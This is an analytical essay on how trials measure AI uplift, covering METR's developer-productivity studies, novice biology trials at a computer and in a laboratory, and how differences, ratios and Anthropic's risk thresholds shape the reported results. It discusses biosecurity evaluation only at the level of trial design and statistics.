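Familiarity with the code seems to have contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on tasks that developers knew more about. Developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had already used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody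 clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups are tentative because the trial had only 16 developers.

AI slowed these developers down even though they were free to ignore it. A developer who knew exactly when AI would help and cared only about speed would never lose time by having it, but these developers misjudged how much it would help. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept a slower job in exchange for an easier one, though the extra time still counted as a loss in the trial.

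An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. So programming experience alone does not make AI a hindrance. The Google participants all did an assigned task, while METR's developers worked on projects they knew very well, and the tools also differed.

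### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considers both results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

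Some developers declined to take part in METR's trial, so it lost people who expected a lot from AI. Others took part, but between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on eight of them and 8 hours on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds those two tasks from a randomised trial, the measured saving will be 10%. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits. The estimate is valid for the eight remaining tasks but understates the saving across all ten.

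The refusals were partly about pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Timing the work also became difficult, because people using AI agents would start on something else while they waited. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

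Every redesign METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing their own, but would make the experiment less realistic. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce selective choice of tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join, and METR would need a larger sample.

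There is also a question of which tasks to count, because people change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) gives an example in which a document always takes 1 hour to write, while AI cuts the time for a code change from 5 hours to 1. In a ten-hour day split evenly between the two, a developer without AI produces five documents and one code change. With AI, the same split yields five of each. That leads to three different measures of productivity:

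- The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 10, a gain of 67%.
- The new day's work would have taken 30 hours without AI, a gain of 200%.
- The value of the output rises by 124%, if value is the square root of documents times code changes.

The gain in value usually lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones. The first leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well, and the second includes work that wasn't worth 5 hours of anyone's time. In METR's survey, the median worker similarly reported being three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question.

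METR questions even the lower figures. Its staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### More people, or more capable people

Novice uplift and expert uplift create different dangers. If AI lets beginners do what once took years of training, more people could do harm, including some who would never have had the patience or stability to finish a degree. If AI helps people who are already highly skilled, the number of capable people may hardly change, but the most dangerous of them can attempt things nobody could do before.

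Precautions that work against novices may do little about experts. A company could reserve its most sensitive biology help for verified researchers, which would keep it from most novices, but a malicious expert might well pass the check. Experts' dangerous questions can also look much like ordinary research, so a filter strict enough to stop them would hinder many legitimate scientists.

A trial has to recruit the people the policy is about. Testing a model against OpenAI's threshold for help to novices requires beginners, while testing it against thresholds based on replacing scarce experts, like Anthropic's, requires teams that are already strong. Finding no uplift among students would be very weak evidence about whether a model meets an expert-replacement threshold.

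In 2024 OpenAI chose to study access to information about known threats, and thought models would probably speed up that access before they helped create novel threats. That was a reasonable guess, but easier access to information doesn't by itself make a novice capable. A beginner may lack practical skills that a chatbot cannot supply, as the Active Site trial suggests, whereas an expert has those skills and may need only an idea or a specialist's advice. Experts could therefore reach a dangerous level first, and a developer that tested only novices would miss it.

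### Stand-ins for malicious users

Researchers can't recruit real terrorists, so they use volunteers. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. These rules are sensible for a study that shows people dangerous information, but they select for law-abiding people. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so their results may understate how far a true beginner would fall short without AI.

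Most of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues examined recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Seven of the studies aimed at least partly to assess what an attacker could do with AI. A trial with volunteers recruited this way can still show whether the AI made a difference to them, but it provides no evidence that the result would hold for an attacker.

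Study participants differ from real attackers in ways that could bias results in either direction. OpenAI's sessions lasted at most five hours, while an attacker could take months. The time limit might make uplift look too small if people need longer to learn how to get good answers from AI, or too large if people without AI would eventually find the same information. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, but people may stop looking once their answers seem good enough for an experiment. Attackers also have to keep their plans secret. They risk exposure if they ask a professor for help, as a student with a legitimate project could, so they may gain more from a chatbot than an honest volunteer would.

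Larger samples would help with some of this, but they would also mean more people who have studied how to cause harm. OpenAI limited its sample partly for that reason. It also used a different biological agent for each task so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. This made the study safer but less realistic, since an attacker would work on a single agent from start to finish.

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by recruiting the people most likely to succeed with AI, such as biology graduates who are also skilled at prompting models. This would probably overstate the uplift for the public, but an overestimate is more useful than an underestimate to a company that wants to know whether anyone could become dangerous with its model.

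### What an average hides

The students' average gain of 0.25 points could mean that each of the 25 students with GPT-4 did slightly better, or that 24 gained nothing and one gained 6.25 points. An employer might not care which, but in biosecurity the second is far more worrying, because one person who becomes capable of an attack matters more than 25 who improve slightly but remain incapable.

The average score can also rise while the best score falls. Among the six invented people at the start, AI raises the average from 45 to 55 but lowers the best score from 70 to 60. If a task is dangerous only when done by someone who scores 70, one person in the group is dangerous without AI and nobody is with it, despite an average uplift of 10 points.

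OpenAI therefore counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it chose as a cause for concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant. Such counts miss smaller gains, such as an improvement from 2 to 7. They also depend on the chosen threshold, so it is better to publish the whole range of scores for both groups.

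Even the full range of scores doesn't show who gained from AI. If the best people with AI outscore the best people without it, AI may have improved the strongest performers, or it may have raised a few weaker ones above them. Researchers can get closer to an answer by testing everyone without AI first, then comparing people in the AI and control groups who started at the same level.

Small trials may include no exceptional users. Paskov and colleagues found a median sample of 110 people. If half of them are in the AI group, and one user in a hundred would gain enormously from AI, there is about a 58% chance that the group of 55 includes no such user (0.99⁵⁵ ≈ 0.58). A model with a million users would have about 10,000 of them.

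## Which tasks are tested: written answers, single steps and whole projects

Two trials tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology tasks. In one, done at a computer, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the other, done in a laboratory, 5.2% of people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of people without it. Both trials used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI can't explain the different results. The participants differed somewhat, but the biggest difference between the trials was the type of work.

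### Answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices for their eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English or sociology, spent two months on about 200 written and multiple-choice questions from six tests, alternating between working with AI and with internet search alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest project.

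On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the success rate rose by a factor of about three and a half. People without AI made little progress as the hours passed, while scores with AI kept rising on most tests, so AI did more than help people reach the same answers sooner.

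Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison favors the novices, who usually had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

The best model working alone scored higher than novices using AI, with 49.2% against 25.3% on a molecular biology test and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench. About 83% of the AI users tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

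Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model's 21.1%. Perhaps the novices did better because they could compare several models and search the web. But a few participants found the questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues ended that part of the study early.

The trial's main weakness is that only ten people answered all the questions on six of the eight task sets, so it provides much less evidence about different novices than about different questions. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, so a typical beginner might gain less.

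### When both groups have the key paper

AI did not help on one of the eight task sets, a long design project in virology. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Before the project began, the researchers gave both groups the published paper describing the method and up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the relevant literature but not search for it. If much of AI's value lies in finding the right source and explaining why it matters, giving everyone the source removes that part of the benefit.

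The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Only about 15 people did this project, too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. AI users scored higher on one of its six parts and lower on three, so the help may also have varied with the kind of work.

A trial could settle this by comparing people given AI, the paper, both or neither. Suppose people without the paper scored 20% alone and 50% with AI, while people with the paper scored about 55% with or without AI. AI would then add 30 points for someone who had to find the method and nothing for someone who already had it. The benefit to real users would depend on how easily they could find the paper. It would be closer to zero if the paper were the first result of an obvious search, and closer to 30 points if a novice wouldn't know what to search for.

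The same project is poorly suited to comparing people with standalone models. The instructions for people accidentally left out one element of the final part, and three of that part's ten marking criteria covered that element. The researchers marked people on the other seven criteria and the models on all ten. Two of the four models also refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal. Neither problem biases the comparison between people with and without AI, since both groups had the same faulty instructions.

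### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They had goals to meet but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had AI.

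The trial began with a warm-up in accurate pipetting, followed by three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final measurement task. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial with the rates they observed.

| Core task | Assumed, no AI | Assumed, AI | Observed, no AI | Observed, AI |
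|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had assumed that AI would help least with growing cells and most with assembling DNA. The observed pattern was the reverse.

The result for all three tasks comes from nine people, four with AI and five without. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

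No single task showed a significant difference either, though the difference for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 62.5%). This analysis is less reliable because having AI could affect who keeps attending.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. By that estimate, if 20% of people could do such a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI. The upper limit of the interval makes an average gain of three and a half times, like the one at the computer, look unlikely for laboratory work with these models.

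People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with AI completed the step (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist. When the researchers analysed progress through each task as a whole, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%. The most likely interpretation is that AI helped modestly, especially in getting started.

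### Why AI helped so little in the laboratory

A chatbot may not be able to teach hands-on skills, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Both groups in the trial named YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as their most helpful resource. People with AI became less convinced of its usefulness between the second week and the eighth, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

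A lack of manual skill doesn't explain very well why AI seemed to help more with some tasks than others. Growing cells depends heavily on technique, yet AI seemed to help most there. Assembling DNA starts with choices that a person can make at a computer, where a language model ought to be useful, but AI users did no better than people without AI.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) traces how far the 77 people with AI got in assembling DNA.

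| Stage | People who reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started with AI | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people as choosing correctly, because it accepted any request that included the right materials, even alongside wrong ones. On that count, 21% of those who chose correctly (12 of 56) managed the practical work. On the new count, 41% did (12 of 29). Wrong choices stopped 31 people, and another 17 chose correctly but failed the practical work. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

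If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, those who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

The table covers only people with AI, so it is more useful for explaining why they failed than why they did no better than the control group. If people without AI chose the wrong materials just as often, the AI's bad advice led to no more mistakes than ignorance did. If they chose better, AI did harm at that stage and made up for it elsewhere. Hong and colleagues found that AI users requested materials sooner than the control group but requested the right ones at a similar rate, apparently by the older, looser count. Repeating the stricter count for the control group would be a good test of which explanation is right.

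Participants may also have used the models poorly. The models could comment on photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Participants who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that usage doesn't matter, because people who are stuck ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from asking them.

The effects of poor prompting and wrong advice are hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on badly written prompts and made several consequential mistakes that the newer models don't make. More skilled prompting or a newer model might have produced the right answer, so either could raise uplift without any improvement in users' manual skill.

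As in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the time limit could have made the uplift look larger or smaller. AI users who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. With more weeks, AI users might have completed more sequences, or the others might have caught up. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success, and people have time for five attempts with AI or three without. Then 41% succeed with AI and 27% without it, an uplift of 14 points. With ten times as long, over 99% succeed with AI and 96% without, and the uplift falls to about 4 points.

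The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. At the completion rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The trial is good evidence against the predicted 15-point gain, but it does not rule out that AI doubled the completion rate.

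Of these explanations, wrong advice and low power have the most direct support, and they reinforce each other. Even if better advice had doubled both the number of people who assembled the DNA and the number who completed the whole sequence, completion rates would have been about 10% against 6.6%, a difference that a trial of this size would usually miss.

### How steps multiply

A person has to complete every step to complete a project. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows three invented projects of three steps each.

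| What AI does | Whole project, no AI | Whole project, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all three steps from 50% to 70% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Raises two steps from 50% to 70%; the third stays at 5% | 1.25% | 2.45% |
| Leaves two steps at 50%; raises the third from 5% to 25% | 1.25% | 6.25% |

In the first project, AI makes success on each step 1.4 times as likely and success on the whole project 2.7 times as likely. An evaluator who tested only one step would greatly underestimate how much AI helps with the project.

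In the second project, AI helps just as much on two of the steps, but the success rate for the whole project rises by only 1.2 percentage points. A trial would need about 2,000 people per group to detect that increase reliably, compared with about 55 for the first project. An evaluator who tested only the two easier steps would see a large gain, even though AI hardly changes how often the whole project succeeds.

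When every step of a project must succeed, AI that helps with only one step can raise the chance of finishing more than AI that helps with several. Raising the success rate of one step from 5% to 10% doubles the chance of finishing the project, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%. The average gain per step is therefore a poor guide to the gain on the whole project, and an evaluator needs to know which steps people most often fail.

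A difficult step can also hide progress on the others. Suppose a later model raises success on the difficult step in the second project from 5% to 50%. With the other steps already at 70%, the success rate for the whole project rises from 2.45% to 24.5%. Someone who had tracked only completed projects would have seen almost no change for years and then a tenfold rise. Single steps are therefore worth measuring even while end-to-end success barely changes.

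Something similar happens on the Virology Capabilities Test because its marking is all-or-nothing. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, more than five times as much. If each question had five independent statements, those scores would correspond to judging 55% of statements correctly without AI and 77% with it. The marking therefore probably accounts for some of the contrast between the two trials, but not all of it, since AI users were also ahead when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

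The steps of a real project are seldom independent. Multiplying the observed success rates for the three core laboratory tasks gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, but 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed all three. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with the cells. If exactly the same people passed every step, three steps with 50% success rates would give a 50% chance of finishing. Raising each rate to 70% would then make finishing only 1.4 times as likely.

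For the same reason, one can't cube the pooled estimate of 1.42 and conclude that AI nearly triples success at three laboratory tasks. The trial's statistical model, which allowed for differences in skill between people, gave a gain of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Even the core sequence left out parts of a whole project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified parts of the work, and kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety, so participants never had to obtain what they needed or combine the pieces. Including those steps would have lowered success in both groups, but the effect on uplift would depend on how much AI helps with them.

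Standalone models have trouble with longer work too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could choose and operate specialised biology software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* According to the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, many models were right about 80% of the time when asked to name the tool for a stated purpose, but every model did worse when the same question came up inside a realistic workflow. When models failed to operate the tools, it was usually because they mishandled data or got a step wrong rather than because they lacked knowledge. The models had no hands-on work to do, so a lack of manual skill can't explain those failures.

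### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

The six invented people from the start of this discussion scored 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 without AI. Suppose a different AI system adds 10 points to each person's score, and a trial counts only how many people pass. If the pass mark is 15, everyone passes with or without AI, and if it is 85, nobody does. If it is 45, three people pass without AI and four pass with it. The AI gives everyone the same help in all three cases, but the number of passes changes only on the test of medium difficulty.

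Statisticians call the first problem a ceiling effect and the second a floor effect. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which nearly everyone succeeded, probably had a ceiling effect. One of the three programming tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial had a floor effect, since both groups scored zero.

When almost nobody completes a task with or without AI, a finding of zero uplift still shows that AI did not make the task easy for these people. That is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about completed projects, but less so when the groups are small. If 30% of novices could do a task with AI, a group of eight would still have no successes about 6% of the time.

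Some tasks in Active Site's trial were too hard to show much difference between people with AI and people without it. By the second day, so few people had met the standard in the pipetting warm-up that the researchers let them move on with a looser one. Success on the final measurement task was 10% with AI and 7% without, perhaps partly because the task did not open until the 23rd of 39 sessions. Growing cells had a 55% success rate without AI, close to the middle of the range. AI's apparent strength there may reflect what AI is good at, but this was also the core task on which the trial was most likely to detect a difference.

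Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, or larger pilot studies to better estimate how many people succeed without AI. Studies can also include tasks of varied difficulty and record partial progress, as theirs did. Partial progress is easier to detect than completion, but its importance depends on whether people can complete the remaining steps. If AI helps twice as many people reach a step where they all fail, no more people complete the task, at least until a better model or more practice gets some of them past that step.

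One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, notes that experts had disagreed a good deal about what novices could do without AI. The low success rates provide an estimate that researchers can use to better choose the number of participants and the difficulty of the tasks in the next trial.

### Other routes to the same end

A trial can also measure uplift correctly on one task but miss the uplift AI gives on another route to the same result. Suppose two routes lead to the same harmful result. On route A, 5% of people succeed with or without AI. On route B, 2% succeed without AI and 15% with it. A trial of route A would correctly find no uplift. But someone who picks the best route available would take A without AI and B with it, so AI would triple their chance of success from 5% to 15%.

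Testing only route B would overstate the effect. It would show an uplift of 13 points, but a person choosing between the routes gains 10, because route A was already open to them. An evaluator needs at least a rough estimate of performance on each plausible route, with and without AI. People might also choose the worse route on their own. AI could then help by pointing them to the better one, but a trial with assigned tasks cannot measure that benefit.

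The METR post stresses that Active Site's trial directly tested whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they otherwise could not. The trial did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new. That would be much harder to study, because researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide what counts as success on work nobody has done before.

Easier routes to misuse also deserve attention. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on experience rather than a trial. The cell-growing result supports them slightly, because more than half of the novices without AI managed a task that people had thought required a mentor. If the paper is right, AI might add little on such a route because people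 can already manage much of it, and the danger would come from how many people could succeed, with or without it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They seem to have had several routes to an outbreak in mind, only some of which depend on the skills tested in the trial. If all of the risk depended on those skills, the predicted increase would probably be closer to fivefold. A doubling would make sense if about a quarter of the risk did (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2). The forecasters may instead have doubted that success in a supplied laboratory carries over to the outside world.

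Other tests leave more of the work to the AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. In the same month, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) described a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. These tests are closer to real projects than a science quiz, but they have no human users, so they measure absolute performance. A model that does well on them might give novices the sound advice they lacked in 2025, or it might need less from them, and testing these two possibilities would take two different trials.

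Nobody can run a trial for every route and every model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, although much of that went on working out how to run it. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release. That seems sensible for models that a developer can still restrict, but the results would often come too late for models with published weights.

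## How large an uplift matters: differences, ratios and numbers of people

After a trial, researchers have to choose a number to express its result. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 5% to 17%. The difference is 12 percentage points. The risk ratio is 3.4 (17% divided by 5%). The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure (17 to 83 with AI, 5 to 95 without it), is about 3.9.

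All three figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions of how much AI helped.

| Success rate without AI and with it | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 | 120 |
| 50% and 62% | 12 points | 1.24 | 1.63 | 120 |
| 0.01% and 0.034% | 0.024 points | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.24 |

A rise in the success rate from 50% to 62% adds as many successes as a rise from 5% to 17%, but its risk ratio is only 1.24, compared with 3.4. A rise from 0.01% to 0.034% also has a risk ratio of 3.4, but it adds only one five-hundredth as many successes.

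The risk ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Going from 5% to 17% cuts failures by 13%, while going from 50% to 62% cuts them by 24%, so someone counting failures would think AI helped more on the easier task. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, since swapping successes and failures only inverts it. That is one reason statisticians like it, but few other people are used to thinking in odds.

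The ranking of real results can also depend on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices gained more points from AI on the human pathogens test than on the Virology Capabilities Test (31 against 23), but the ratio was larger on the virology test (5.4 against 4.0).

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI in that trial were "4.16× more accurate", but the confidence interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 5% success rate to 18%, which fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. Multiplying the success rate itself by 4.16 would give 21%.

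The mistake makes little difference here because odds and probabilities are nearly the same when success is rare. It would matter a great deal on an easier task. If half of the people succeeded without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that 81% succeeded with it, only 1.6 times as many. Treating 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies would give a success rate of 208%, which is impossible.

### When almost nobody succeeds without AI

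Ratios become unstable when the control group's success rate is close to zero. Suppose 2% of people can do a task without AI and 12% can do it with AI, so the true risk ratio is 6. A trial has 100 people in each group, and exactly 12 of those with AI succeed. On average two people in the control group will succeed, but there is a 27% chance that only one does, and then the measured ratio is 12. If four succeed, it is 3. There is also a 13% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds, which makes the ratio undefined. Across these cases the difference between the two groups' success rates varies only from 8 to 12 percentage points.

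In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people completed the core tasks that a small change in their number could change the risk ratio a lot. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks, against five of the 76 without it, giving a risk ratio of 0.79. If two fewer people without AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.32, and AI would have seemed to help. The difference in completion rates would have moved from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and most readers would recognise both as close to zero.

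A control group that does well creates the opposite problem. If people without AI already score 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, however good the AI is. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2025.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial on planning the acquisition of a biological weapon, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11), and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Anthropic reported the uplift as ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

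Anthropic judged these results against two thresholds from its threat analysis. Uplift of at least 5×, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not define "raw uplift", which could mean a gain of 80 percentage points or an assisted score of 80%. Either would be an absolute figure rather than a ratio, and the lower threshold included no such alternative.

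With a control score of 25%, no model could have reached 5×, because even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points. The upper threshold could have been met only if "raw uplift" meant the assisted score. The 2.8× threshold was more realistic, since it required an assisted score of 70%.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level. Other evidence also supported caution with Opus 4, including expert testers' observations that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But the trial's results alone were reason for caution, because the ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and the uncertainty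 on that average was far larger than 2.5 percentage points.

A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of successes. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure, so counting only plans without such a failure would have shown no uplift. The scores show that people with Opus 4 got more of the plan right, but not that they were 2.53 times as likely to carry it out.

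Anthropic used different thresholds in a second series of trials, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would probably ruin the protocol.

| Model | Result that Anthropic would treat as notable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures on average | 1.97 and 5.8 failures |
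| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 6.6 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 4.3 failures |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the threshold ratio of 2. The ten people using it averaged 66.8%, and the ratio was 1.97, which implies a control score of about 34%. One more percentage point for the AI group would have brought the ratio to 2. Anthropic later gave the Opus 4.5 average as 61%, a revision several times larger than that one-point shortfall.

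The improvement since Opus 4 also looks smaller as a ratio than in points. Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82 in an earlier trial of the same kind. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was only 8% higher, but the published scores imply that the gain in points rose by almost half, from about 22 to about 33. Anthropic gave participants four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, up from two, and the control group scored higher than in the earlier trial. When the control score is higher, the same gain in points produces a smaller ratio. The extra days may have helped people with AI too, so the better model may not explain all of the larger gain.

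For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the ratio and cut the threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8. It did so because, after consulting experts, it judged that the stricter number better represented the obstacles to turning a complex protocol into physical work. The change affected the result for Mythos Preview, whose 4.3 failures would have crossed the old threshold.

Lowering the threshold from an average of 4.5 failures to 1.8 was a larger change than it looks. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 4.5 would mean a 25% chance of each, and about 0.6% of protocols would have none (0.75¹⁸). An average of 1.8 would mean a 10% chance of each, and about 15% would have none (0.9¹⁸). Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so these percentages are only a rough guide. If what matters is whether a protocol works, the threshold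 of 4.5 gave a very early warning, but with a threshold of 1.8, working protocols may start to appear before a model crosses it.

An average number of failures with AI is an absolute measure. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial still had a control group of six, but the threshold did not depend on that group's results. If people without AI improved to an average of 1.7 failures, a model that provided no uplift would cross the threshold.

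### Stating the added risk in absolute terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally favours judging AI by the risk it adds to an existing danger, but argues that the added risk should be stated in absolute terms. In its example, a 5% rise in deaths would be far more serious for heart attacks than for shark attacks. If heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks killed ten, a 5% rise would mean 50,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks and one more every two years from sharks.

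Other industries already set limits in this way. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator who knew only that a new part doubles this risk couldn't tell whether to object, because the result would be well within the limit if the risk started at one in a hundred billion but over it if the risk started at one in a billion. An equivalent limit for AI would cap how many percentage points a system may add to the probability of a stated amount of damage.

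Such a limit must also specify which dangers it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company set a separate limit of one added percentage point for each of ten kinds of attack, it could add about ten points in total without exceeding any of them.

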